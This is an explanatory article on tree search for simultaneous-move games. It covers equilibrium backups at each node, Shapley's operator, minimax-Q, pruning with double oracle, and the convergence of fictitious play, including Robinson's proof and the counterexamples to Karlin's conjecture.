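# Game-tree search that solves an equilibrium at each node, and stochastic fictitious play as the solver

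## Why does ordinary tree search fail when players move at the same time?

Game-tree search methods choose a move by examining the positions that could follow from it. They evaluate future positions and work back to the current one, using a rule called the backup to compute each position's value from the values of its successors. In chess and Go the backup is simple because players take turns and see each other's moves, so a sensible player picks the best successor.

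A position may have no single best successor when players move simultaneously, as in rock-paper-scissors, or when they hold private information, as in poker. Some programs for simultaneous games therefore treat every position as a small game. They solve it for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and pass the players' expected payoffs up the tree. One way to find the equilibrium is stochastic fictitious play, which *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (Mahlau, Schubert and Rosenhahn, 2024) uses. In this method, simulated players repeatedly adjust to one another's strategies, favouring better actions without always picking the best one.

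### Backups when players take turns

A game tree has a node for each state of the game and an edge for each legal move. The root is the current position, and the leaves are the positions where play ends, each with a result such as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If one person makes all the decisions, as in a puzzle, the program uses a maximising backup, which gives each node the value of its best child. Chess has two opponents, so chess programs use a minimax backup. They record every value from the first player's side, then take the maximum where the first player moves and the minimum where the second does.

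Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, works through a small example in which the first player has three moves and the opponent has three replies to each. The leaves are worth 6, 1 and 2 under the first move; 3, 4 and 2 under the second; and 1, 6 and 5 under the third. The opponent would choose the lowest value in each group, which is 1, 2 and 1 respectively. The first player therefore chooses the second move, and the root is worth 2, even though each of the other two moves has a leaf worth 6.

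A full tree is usually far too large to search. A tree with w moves at every node and a depth of d moves has w^d leaves, and a typical chess position has roughly 35 moves. Programs therefore stop at some depth and estimate the value of the positions they reach, traditionally with a formula that counts pieces and other features. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, combined about 8,000 such features and searched up to 330 million positions a second.

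However good the estimates are, minimax relies on a position's value not depending on how the players reached it, which holds in turn-based games with no hidden information. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) explains that this lets the algorithm work from the bottom of the tree upwards without knowing anything about play higher up. Minimax also relies on the order of moves, since each minimum in Plaat's tree represents an opponent who has already seen the first player's move and is replying to it.

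### One node of matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them together. The matcher wins a point if the coins agree and loses a point if they differ. A payoff table describes the whole game, with a row for each of one player's actions and a column for each of the other's. The cells below hold the matcher's payoff, and the opponent receives the negative of each number.

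| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher plays heads | +1 | −1 |
| Matcher plays tails | −1 | +1 |

*Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games* (Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues, 2013) describes longer games in which every node is a table of this kind and each cell leads to either a final result or another table. The number in each cell is the value of the state it leads to, and the one-shot game defined by these numbers is the node's stage game.

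Minimax cannot evaluate this node without assuming that one player moves first. If the opponent moves first, the matcher can always show the same side, so the node is worth +1. If the matcher moves first, the opponent can always show the other side, so the node is worth −1. Changing only the move order therefore changes the value from the best result the game allows to the worst. *Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) explains that, in general, a turn-based version of a simultaneous game is too optimistic for the player who goes last, because it lets that player react to the other's move, which the real game does not allow.

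The error spreads to decisions higher in the tree. Suppose that one step earlier the matcher, choosing alone, can either enter the pennies node or take a certain +0.5. A program that has backed up +1 will enter, although a competent opponent can hold the average result there to 0. A program that has backed up −1 would instead accept a certain loss of 0.5 to avoid a fair game.

The 0 comes from letting the players choose at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and a pure strategy puts all its probability on one action. Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability p. The matcher's expected payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2p if the opponent shows tails. An opponent who knows p but not the matcher's actual choice picks the action that gives the matcher less, so the matcher's expected payoff is −|2p − 1|. This is largest at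 p = 1/2, where it equals 0. The opponent can also hold the matcher to an average of 0 by showing heads half the time, so neither player can guarantee a better result, and 0 is the value of the node.

Randomising has removed the importance of going first. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, makes the point with rock-paper-scissors. Someone who must announce a move before the other player chooses can always be beaten. Someone who has to announce only probabilities, with the random draw made after the reply, can protect themselves by giving each action one chance in three. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every finite two-player game of pure opposition. Write A for the payoff table, x and y for the two players' mixed strategies, and xᵀAy for the row player's expected payoff. The minimax theorem then states that

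max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy).

The row player commits first on the left side, and the column player commits first on the right. In matching pennies, the left side is −1 and the right side is +1 if the players may use only pure strategies. Both sides are 0 with mixed strategies.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A player's best response is a strategy that earns them the most against the other players' given strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the rest, so nobody gains by changing only their own strategy. Matching pennies has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players show heads with probability one half.

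The probabilities need not be equal. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a version in which the matcher earns 1 for two heads, 2 for two tails and nothing otherwise. At equilibrium both players choose heads with probability 2/3, and the game is worth 2/3 to the matcher. The example also shows why a program needs the whole mixture, not just a best response to it. If the opponent plays heads with probability 2/3, heads and tails both earn the matcher 2/3 on average, so always playing heads is a best response. But an opponent who notices will switch to tails, and the matcher's payoff will fall to 0.

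Exploitability measures this danger as the gap between the value of the game and what a strategy earns against an opponent who best responds to it. In ordinary matching pennies, a strategy that shows heads with probability p has exploitability |2p − 1|. Showing heads 60% of the time loses up to 0.2 a round on average, and always showing the same side loses up to 1. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability 0. For a set of strategies, one for each player, researchers also report the Nash gap, or NashConv, which adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response.

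Low exploitability is a guarantee against the worst case, but it can be a poor guide to ordinary strength. In Schmid's example, a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. Computing exploitability exactly also requires a pass through the entire game tree, which is infeasible in large games. Experimenters then train an approximate best responder or play programs against each other. Match results depend on which programs are included, and they can form cycles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

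### Why the players' interests matter

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every cell, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-payoff game, also called fully cooperative, all players receive the same payoff. General-sum games have no such restriction, so players' interests may partly coincide and partly conflict. Outside the zero-sum case, each cell of the table may need a separate payoff for each player instead of a single number.

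In a two-player zero-sum game, unlike in games generally, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so the search can pass a single value up from each node. A player can also use any equilibrium strategy without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds an equilibrium of a payoff table in time polynomial in the table's size.

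A position where players move at the same time can have several equilibria with different values. For example, two cooks meet in a narrow kitchen, and each steps left or right. Both receive 1 if they choose opposite sides and 0 if they collide. There are two equilibria in which they pass safely, each worth 1, and a third in which both choose at random and collide half the time, worth 0.5. A maximising backup over pairs of moves would record 1, which is correct only if the cooks can agree on who takes which side. If each follows a different one of the two safe equilibria, they collide and receive 0. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem, and changing how the search calculates the node's value cannot solve it.

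Adding players has much the same effect as dropping the zero-sum condition. Schmid notes that any two-player general-sum game becomes a three-player zero-sum game when you add a dummy player who has no actions and whose payoff offsets the total of the other two. A four-player contest can therefore lack a unique value even if its scores always sum to zero. Nash's theorem still guarantees that every finite game has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies, but finding one is PPAD-complete in general, which complexity theorists treat as evidence that no algorithm solves every case quickly.

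### Hidden moves and hidden cards

Simultaneous play is a form of imperfect information, which means that some player lacks relevant knowledge. If the opponent in matching pennies turns the coin first and covers it with a hand, the matcher moves second but knows no more than before, so the game is strategically unchanged. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) points out that any turn-based game can also be made simultaneous by giving the idle player a single dummy move. A chess position then becomes a table with one row or one column, and solving it means taking the ordinary maximum or minimum.

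Yu, Olshevsky and Chin (2024) observe in *Tree Search for Simultaneous Move Games via Equilibrium Approximation* that, among games of imperfect information, those with simultaneous moves and an otherwise visible state are the closest to chess. A player doesn't know only the other's current move, and learns it as soon as both have chosen. Both players then see the same state, and how they reached it no longer matters. Schmid compares two variants of chess. In the first, both sides move at once, but each still sees the full board before every turn. The second hides the opponent's pieces on some squares, so a player's uncertainty can last from one move to the next.

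Private cards cause the same lasting uncertainty. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with a jack, a queen and a king, two players each put in one chip and receive one card. Suppose the first player bets another chip and the second holds the queen. Compared with folding, calling gains three chips if the first player has the jack and loses one if the first player has the king. If the first player always bets with the king, calling is better than folding only when that player also bluffs with the jack more than a third of the time. A search therefore cannot work out the value of the second player's decision from the moves below it alone, because that value depends on a bluffing rate set earlier in the game.

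In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) state that changing a strategy at one point typically changes what is optimal both earlier and later, so solving a separate table at each visible state is not enough for poker. Some programs instead search over public belief states, which combine what everyone has seen with probabilities for what each player privately holds.

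AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go through self-play, replaced the hand-written evaluation with a neural network, but its search was still built for players who take turns. *MAPLE* (2026) describes how the network learns to match the move probabilities from the search. If the search wrongly lets one player react to the other's move, that error will also distort what the network learns.

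## How does a search solve an equilibrium at every node?

An equilibrium backup gives each node the players' expected payoffs at an equilibrium of its stage game. *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kovařík and Lisý, 2017) calls two-player zero-sum games with simultaneous moves "stacked matrix games". The search solves these matrix games from the bottom of the tree up.

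### The steps of the search

Suppose the program is at state s and looks d rounds ahead. In each round every player picks one action, and the full list of their choices is a joint action, written a. The search takes six steps:

1. Find the state s′ that each joint action leads to, then do the same from each of those states, stopping at depth d or where the game ends.
2. Give each leaf a value for every player. This is the actual result if the game has ended, and otherwise an estimate from a formula or a neural network.
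3. At each node whose children all have values, build the stage game. Player i's payoff for joint action a is Q_i(s, a) = r_i(s, a) + γV_i(s′).
4. Solve the stage game for an equilibrium, which gives each player j a mixed strategy x_j.
5. Pass up each player's expected payoff, V_i(s) = Σ_a x_1(a_1) × … × x_n(a_n) × Q_i(s, a).
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 one level higher, until the root has a strategy and a value.

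In step 3, r_i is any reward player i receives immediately, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Many board games have no discounting and no rewards before the end, so each cell holds the child's value. If dice or a shuffled deck affects the next state, the search averages V_i over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities.

The program draws its move from its own strategy at the root. Once everyone has moved, it searches again from the new state.

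*Algorithms for Computing Strategies in Two-Player Simultaneous Move Games* (Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) uses the name backward induction for the exact version of this method, which searches to the end of the game. Under a time limit, the search stops at a fixed depth and uses iterative deepening, going to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on until time runs out. A search to depth d already contains solutions to depth d − 1 for the states that could follow, so the program can reuse some of the work on the next move.

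Albatross, the program by Mahlau and colleagues, also uses fixed-depth search during training. As in AlphaZero, a neural network estimates the values of the leaves and learns from the search's results at the root.

### A tree with two levels

In this example of a zero-sum game, both players choose between two actions at the root. If both choose their first action, they reach a second node and choose again. Any other pair of actions ends the game. The tables show the row player's payoffs, and v is the value of the second node.

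| Root | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | v | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 |

| Lower node | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

The search starts at the lower node. If the row player picks row 1 with probability p, the expected payoff is 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 against column 1 and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p against column 2. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p = 1/3. Both payoffs are then 1/3, and the search passes this value up the tree.

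If the row player picks row 1 with probability p at the root, their expected payoff is pv against column 1 and 1 − p against column 2. For positive v, these are equal at p = 1/(1 + v). With v = 1/3, p is 3/4 and the value of the whole game is 1/4.

A search that makes the players take turns at the lower node passes a different value up the tree. If the row player moves second there, the column player limits its loss by choosing column 2, and the row player replies with row 2, so v = 1. If the row player moves first, the column player can reply to either row with a column that gives −1, so v = −1. The next table shows what happens when the search uses each value but solves the root correctly. The last column assumes that the row player then plays the lower node well.

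| Lower node solved as | v | Probability of row 1 at the root | Value the search gives the root | Payoff this mix really guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous game | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Row player moves second | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Row player moves first | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The optimistic search estimates a value of 1/2, but its strategy guarantees only 1/6. The pessimistic search's strategy never lets play reach the lower node, even though that node favours the row player. An opponent who notices this can hold the row player to 0 by always playing column 1.

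### Shapley's operator

A search can work backward from the last moves in a finite tree, but not in a game that can return to an earlier state or go on forever. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) dealt with such games. A stochastic game, also called a Markov game, moves from state to state according to the players' joint action and possibly chance. Attia and Oliu-Barton's *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2019) calls it the first general dynamic model of a game, and credits Shapley with proving that the zero-sum version has a value when players discount the future.

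The proof rests on an operator, a rule that turns one guess about the value of every state into another. Write val for the value of a zero-sum payoff table, a and b for the two players' actions, and P(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability of moving to s′. Shapley's operator T turns a guess V into

(TV)(s) = val over a, b of [ r(s, a, b) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′) ].

Sorin's *The Operator Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* describes the table inside the brackets, called the stage game, as a game played once, with the evaluation of the new state added to the payoff. Applying T once performs one equilibrium backup at every state. A search from s to depth d with leaf estimates V computes (TᵈV)(s) as the root's value, but visits only states the players can reach from s.

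T is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses V and W closer together. If ‖V − W‖ is the largest difference between them at any state, then ‖TV − TW‖ ≤ γ‖V − W‖, with γ below 1.

To prove it, first take two payoff tables A and B whose matching entries differ by at most δ. Some row strategy x guarantees val(A) in table A. Its expected payoff is a weighted average of entries, so against any column strategy it earns at most δ less in B than in A. So x guarantees at least val(A) − δ in B, which means val(B) ≥ val(A) − δ. The same argument with the tables swapped gives val(A) ≥ val(B) − δ, so the two values differ by at most δ.

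At any state, the stage games that V and W produce have the same rewards, so their corresponding entries differ only by γ times an average of V(s′) − W(s′), which is at most γ‖V − W‖. By the previous step, the values of the two games also differ by at most γ‖V − W‖. This holds at every state, which proves the claim.

T therefore has at most one fixed point, because if there were two, T would have to bring them closer together while leaving both where they were. Applying T repeatedly from any starting guess converges to the fixed point V*, and each application multiplies the error by at most γ. V* is also the value of the endless game. If no single payoff exceeds M in size, everything after round k changes the total by at most γᵏM/(1 − γ), so the values of longer and longer finite games approach V*.

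The same inequality shows how much a search improves on its leaf estimates. If every estimate is within ε of the truth, the value at the root of a depth-d search is within γᵈε. With γ = 0.9 and three rounds of search, an error of 0.2 at the leaves becomes at most 0.146 at the root. Becker and Sunberg use this effect to show that even a shallow search reduces the errors of a learned value function. Without discounting, the error is only guaranteed not to grow. If the root table's entries are off by up to δ, the strategy computed from them can fall short of the true value by up to 2δ, twice the bound on the error in the root value.

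Shapley's model had a chance of stopping instead of a discount factor. If the game has at least a 10% chance of ending in every round, the expected total is at most M + 0.9M + 0.81M + … = 10M. The lecture notes *Shapley’s Stochastic Games* give the general bound. A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a 90% chance of continuing. Without discounting or a chance of stopping, an optimal strategy may not exist, because a player can benefit from putting off a risky action forever. According to Attia and Oliu-Barton, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1982 that zero-sum stochastic games still have a value in a limiting sense.

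Maximising is the special case with one player. If the opponent has only one action, the table has a single column, its value is its largest entry, and the operator becomes

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ].

This is the standard update for a Markov decision process, the usual model of a single decision-maker in a changing environment. Minimax for turn-taking games is also a special case, because each table then has only one row or column.

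The proof needs every table to have a single value, which general-sum games do not guarantee. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* notes that Fink extended Shapley's proof that an equilibrium exists to many players and general payoffs, but repeated backups may fail to find one. In a finite tree, however, if the search solves every table exactly, the strategies it finds together form an equilibrium of the whole tree, whichever equilibrium it picks at each node.

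### Minimax-Q

T requires the rules of the game, including the probabilities of moving between states. In Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the player learns from experience instead. Littman's algorithm, minimax-Q, stores an estimate Q(s, a, b) for each pair of actions. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it updates

Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a, b) + α[r + γV(s′)],

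where the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. It then solves the table Q(s, ·, ·) by linear programming to get a new strategy and a new V(s). Ordinary Q-learning, the one-player method it extends, keeps no record of the opponent's action and takes a maximum instead.

Littman compared the two methods on a small soccer game. Two players on a four-by-five grid each choose a direction or stand still, and the game carries out their moves in random order. If an attacker always makes the same choice in a given position, a defender can block the attacker forever, so good play has to be random. Each method trained one policy against a random player and another against a second learner of the same kind, for a million steps each.

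All four policies won more than 99% of their games against a random player. Littman then froze each policy and trained a challenger to beat it. The minimax-Q policies won 35.0% and 37.5% of games against their challengers, while neither Q-learning policy won any. A perfect policy would have won about half, so minimax-Q had not finished learning. Minimax-Q also did better only in this worst case. A Q-learning policy did best against a simple hand-written opponent, winning 76.3% of its games, a result Littman attributed to luck.

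### How quickly the cost grows

With n players and m actions each, a node has mⁿ children, and a search to depth d has mⁿᵈ leaves. For two players with four actions each, a node has 16 children and a depth-3 search has 4,096 leaves. For four players, a node has 256 children and the same search has about 16.8 million leaves, and it must solve 65,793 stage games to reach the root. Mahlau and colleagues name this growth as a main limitation of Albatross, since a search that can evaluate only a fraction of the nodes adds little to the network's own predictions.

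Treating a team as one player does not help much. Kumar, Guan and Tsiotras (2026) study teams of pursuers who chase evaders around a network in *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs*. If three pursuers and two evaders have five moves each, the pursuing team has 125 joint moves and the evading team has 25, so the table has 3,125 cells. On a network of 50 points, the five can stand in 312.5 million arrangements, and Shapley's method would need to solve a table for each arrangement in every round of updates.

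Kumar and colleagues therefore solve only small contests in advance, such as one or two pursuers against one evader. Two pursuers and one evader have only 125,000 arrangements on the same network. The program divides a larger game into these contests and uses their exact solutions to estimate the values of the leaves and guide the search. These estimates ignore cooperation between the separate groups, so the program has to find it by searching over the whole team's moves.

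### Pruning

Chess programs save work with alpha-beta pruning, which skips moves once it is clear they cannot affect the result. In Plaat's small tree, the first player's second move is worth 2. The opponent's first reply to the third move leads to a leaf worth 1, so the third move is worth at most 1 and the search can skip its other two leaves.

Mixed strategies make this harder, because even a rarely used cell can affect the value. At the lower node of the worked example, both players choose their first action a third of the time, so they reach the cell worth 3 in only one game in nine on average. Yet changing that 3 to a 4 raises the node's value from 1/3 to 3/7.

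Bošanský and colleagues use two methods to avoid solving every table in a two-player zero-sum game. The first runs alpha-beta on two turn-based versions of the position. In one, the player always moves second. They can ignore the extra information and play their equilibrium strategy, so they do at least as well as in the simultaneous game, and the result is an upper bound on their true value. The version where they always move first gives a lower bound. If the bounds match, the search has the exact value without solving any simultaneous game. For example, the table with rows (2, 0) and (3, 4) is worth 3 to the row player whether they move first or second, so it is also worth 3 when both players move together. The lower node in the worked example has bounds of −1 and 1, so the search still has to solve that table.

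The second method, double oracle, builds the table gradually, starting with one action for each player. It solves this small game, searches each player's full list of actions for the best response to the other's current strategy, adds those responses to the table, and solves the game again. When neither player has a better response outside the table, the solution is an equilibrium of the full game. If each player has ten actions and the process stops with three each in the table, it has needed at most 51 of the 100 cells, and the alpha-beta bounds let it skip some of those.

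The table gives their measurements for games solved to the end. In Goofspiel, players bid cards from their hands for prize cards. The pursuit game has two units chasing one evader on a grid. In the random games, each pair of actions has a good, neutral or bad score, and the scores are summed.

| Game | Plain backward induction | With alpha-beta bounds | With bounds and double oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
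| Goofspiel, 7 cards in a known order, win–draw–loss scoring | 32 million nodes, over 2.5 hours | 198,986 nodes, under 4 minutes | 79,105 nodes, under 3 minutes |
| Pursuit, 5 × 5 grid, 6 moves | 49 million nodes, over 13 hours | 42,001 nodes, almost 10 minutes | 6,692 nodes, under 3 minutes |
| Random games, 4 actions each, 7 moves | 18 million nodes, almost 3.5 hours | over 10 million nodes, almost 3 hours | 2 million nodes, just over 80 minutes |

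The node counts leave out positions that only alpha-beta visited, so the times are the fairer comparison.

The savings depend on how often players need to randomise. Bošanský and colleagues found that players randomised at equilibrium in only 321 of about 18,400 states in five-card Goofspiel, but in about 70% of states in a random game with five moves. The alpha-beta bounds are most useful where players don't need to randomise. In Oshi-Zumo, a game in which players bid coins to push a wrestler off a board, the bounds cut one calculation from almost two hours to 1.5 seconds, because the whole game had an equilibrium without randomisation.

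How much pruning helps also depends on the payoffs. When Goofspiel players tried to win by as many points as possible, rather than just to win, the bounds matched less often and the fastest method took almost 13 minutes instead of three. In games with completely random final payoffs, pruning removed just over a tenth of the nodes, and the extra work made the search slower than plain backward induction.

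### What can solve the table at a node

The algorithm does not specify how to find the equilibrium in step 4. The choice of solver determines which games the search can handle and, in some cases, which value it passes up to the parent node.

| Solver | Where it applies | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | Two-player zero-sum tables | The exact value and an optimal strategy |
| Support enumeration | Small tables with any payoffs | One exact Nash equilibrium |
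| Fictitious play | Reliably in two-player zero-sum tables, and in some others | Average strategies that approach a Nash equilibrium |
| Stochastic fictitious play | Zero-sum tables and some others | An approximate logit equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but still make mistakes |
| Regret matching | Two-player zero-sum tables | Average strategies that approach a Nash equilibrium |

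Linear programming finds the largest payoff that a strategy can guarantee against every opposing action. It needs one inequality for each of the opponent's actions. For the lower node in the example, it maximises v subject to 4p − 1 ≥ v, 1 − 2p ≥ v and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, which gives p = 1/3 and v = 1/3.

Support enumeration tries combinations of supports, where a player's support is the set of actions they use with positive probability. For each combination, it looks for probabilities that make each player's used actions equally good and the others no better. At the lower node, all four combinations with one action per player fail, and the combination in which both players use both actions succeeds. Mahlau and colleagues use a version that tries small, balanced supports first. Two players with six actions each have 63 × 63 = 3,969 combinations, and with three or more players, checking each combination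 requires solving nonlinear equations. If the table has several equilibria, the order in which combinations are tried determines which one the search passes up the tree.

The other three methods simulate repeated play. Each round takes little computation and the program can stop at any time, which suits a search with thousands of tables to solve, but the answer is approximate. If the solver's value is off by up to η at every node, the error at the root of a depth-d zero-sum search is at most γᵈε + η(1 + γ + … + γᵈ⁻¹), where ε is again the error at the leaves. With no discounting, three levels of search can add as much as 3η to the leaf error.

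Stochastic fictitious play also approximates a logit equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium. A number called the precision sets how strongly the simulated players favour better actions. At precision 0 they choose uniformly at random, and the lower node is worth (3 − 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1/2 to the row player instead of its Nash value of 1/3. As the precision rises without limit, the value approaches 1/3. At any fixed precision, running the solver longer brings its estimate closer to the logit equilibrium's value, which may differ from the Nash value.

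## When does fictitious play reach an equilibrium, and how fast?

Fictitious play solves a payoff table by simulating repeated play. In each round, every player best responds to the others' average play so far. George Brown developed the method at the RAND Corporation to solve games on early computers. *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions* (Brown, 1949) describes several systems of equations that converge to a solution of the game, including step-by-step versions for digital machines. Brown published the method under the name "fictitious play" in 1951.

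### The algorithm on a small table

Let A be the row player's payoff table in a two-player zero-sum game. In round 1, each player chooses any action. After t rounds, let x and y be the row and column players' average strategies, which give the share of rounds in which each player chose each action. In the next round, the row player picks the row with the largest entry in Ay, and the column player picks the column with the smallest entry in xᵀA. Both averages then move a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the new actions. The solver returns the averages, not the latest actions. In Brown's version the players choose in turn, but in most later work they choose simultaneously.

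The lower node from the earlier example has rows (3, −1) and (−1, 1). At equilibrium, each player picks their first action with probability 1/3, and the value is 1/3. If the column player has played column 1 c₁ times and column 2 c₂ times, the row player would have earned 3c₁ − c₂ in total by always playing row 1 and c₂ − c₁ by always playing row 2. Row 1 is therefore a best response when c₂ ≤ 2c₁. By the same reasoning, column 1 is a best response when the row player has played row 2 at least twice as often as row 1.

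In the table below, both players start with their first action, and ties go to the first action. The last three columns give the position at the end of each run of identical rounds. The Nash gap, which papers on zero-sum games usually call the duality gap, is the largest entry of Ay minus the smallest entry of xᵀA.

| Rounds | Row and column played | Share of row 1 | Share of column 1 | Nash gap |
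|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2–4 | 1, 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 5–12 | 2, 2 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 13–17 | 2, 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 18–20 | 1, 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 21–28 | 1, 2 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 29–45 | 2, 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 46–54 | 2, 1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

The actions cycle through the same four cells forever, in runs that get longer. The players stay at row 2 and column 2 for 8, 17, 23, 32 and 41 rounds on successive visits. But each run is a smaller share of the whole history than the last, so the averages spiral towards 1/3. The gap sometimes rises along the way, but it is down to 0.11 after 246 rounds.

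The value converges sooner than the strategies. After 20 rounds the gap is still 0.50, but the two average strategies played against each other earn the row player 0.345, just 0.012 above the equilibrium value. In this table the error in the value is 6(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3), where p and q are the average shares of row 1 and column 1, so it is small whenever either player is close to equilibrium.

### What Robinson proved

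Julia Robinson proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) that the gap goes to zero in every finite two-player zero-sum game, whatever the starting actions and however the players break ties. The game's value and the expected payoff of the average strategies both lie between the smallest entry of xᵀA and the largest entry of Ay, so the expected payoff also converges to the value.

The proof is by induction on the size of the table. Suppose every row and every column is a best response at least once during a stretch of s rounds. Then no action's total payoff against the history can be far behind the best, and the gap at the end of the stretch is at most a constant times s/t. If some action is never a best response during the stretch, nobody plays it, so the players are effectively using a smaller table, where the result already holds.

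### Other games, and Shapley's cycle

Outside zero-sum games, whether fictitious play converges depends on the type of game. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) lists the main classes where it does. One is nondegenerate two-player games in which one player has only two actions. Nondegeneracy rules out certain ties between payoffs, and it matters even in 2 × 2 games. Miyasawa proved in 1961 that fictitious play converges in 2 × 2 games under one tie-breaking rule, but Monderer and Sela showed in 1996 that it can fail to converge under another.

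Convergence also holds in potential games. In these games, a function of everyone's actions, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. Common-payoff games are the simplest case, with the shared payoff as the potential. The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the averages approach, and that equilibrium need not be the best one.

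In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a 3 × 3 game in which fictitious play fails to reach an equilibrium. One version is below, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's number, and the column player wants to be one ahead, with 1 following 3. The only equilibrium is for both to choose uniformly at random, which gives each an expected payoff of 1/3. Suppose both start with action 1. The column player switches to 2, and after a while the row player follows. The column player then switches to 3, the row player follows again, and play continues this way around a cycle of six cells.

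If ties go to the lower-numbered action, the runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 11, 17, 26, 39 and 58 rounds. Eventually each run is about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest run makes up about a third of the history. The averages therefore keep circling the equilibrium without approaching it. After 165 rounds, the row player could still gain 0.23 by switching from their average strategy to a best response. In the zero-sum example the runs also get longer, but by roughly constant amounts, so each run's share of the history shrinks toward zero.

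### Karlin's conjecture

Robinson's theorem gives no rate of convergence, but Shapiro derived a bound from her proof in 1958. For a table with m rows and n columns, the gap after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For a 2 × 2 table, the bound shrinks as t^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many rounds. For a 10 × 10 table, it shrinks as t^(−1/18), so halving it takes 2¹⁸, or 262,144, times as many.

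Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate is t^(−1/2) for every table. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) disproved one form of the conjecture. In its game, the row player wins 1 if both players choose the same one of n actions and 0 otherwise. Best responses often tie in this game, and Daskalakis and Pan broke the ties in whatever way slowed convergence most. With three actions, this produces a long stretch of slow play on the first two, then returns the players to a position from which the pattern can repeat. The gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3), and with n actions as t^(−1/n).

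Ordinary programs don't break ties this way. When Daskalakis and Pan ran simulations with random tie-breaking, on their own games and tables of random numbers, play appeared to converge at Karlin's rate. They left open the version of the conjecture in which ties are broken by a consistent or random rule, and called it Karlin's weak conjecture. In 2021, Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved the t^(−1/2) rate for tables with positive numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, including the table Daskalakis and Pan had used, if each player breaks ties by a fixed order of priority. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proved the same rate for generalised rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with the same action and break ties the same way.

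### Slow games without ties

In the same year, Wang (2025) disproved the weak conjecture in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* by constructing a 10 × 10 game where the gap shrinks as t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round.

Wang's construction starts from ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Both players face the same problem, so if they start with the same action, they make the same choice every round. An action's score is its total payoff against the opponent's past actions. After t rounds, the gap is twice the highest score divided by t. Since an action earns 0 against itself, its score doesn't change while both players choose it, and the highest score can rise only around a switch to another action. The players choose the three actions in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, so switches become rarer. After 9k² rounds the highest score is 2k, which makes the gap 4/(3√t).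 For example, after 900 rounds the players have chosen the three actions 280, 300 and 320 times, and the gap is 0.044.

For convergence to be slower, the players have to keep switching more often. Wang joined three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play passes from one copy to the next. While the players use one copy, the payoffs between copies reset the scores in the others. Each copy therefore resumes from an earlier point in its pattern, where the runs are shorter. After k turns, which take only about 36k³ rounds, the highest score is about 2k². The gap is then about 1/(9k), which is proportional to t^(−1/3).

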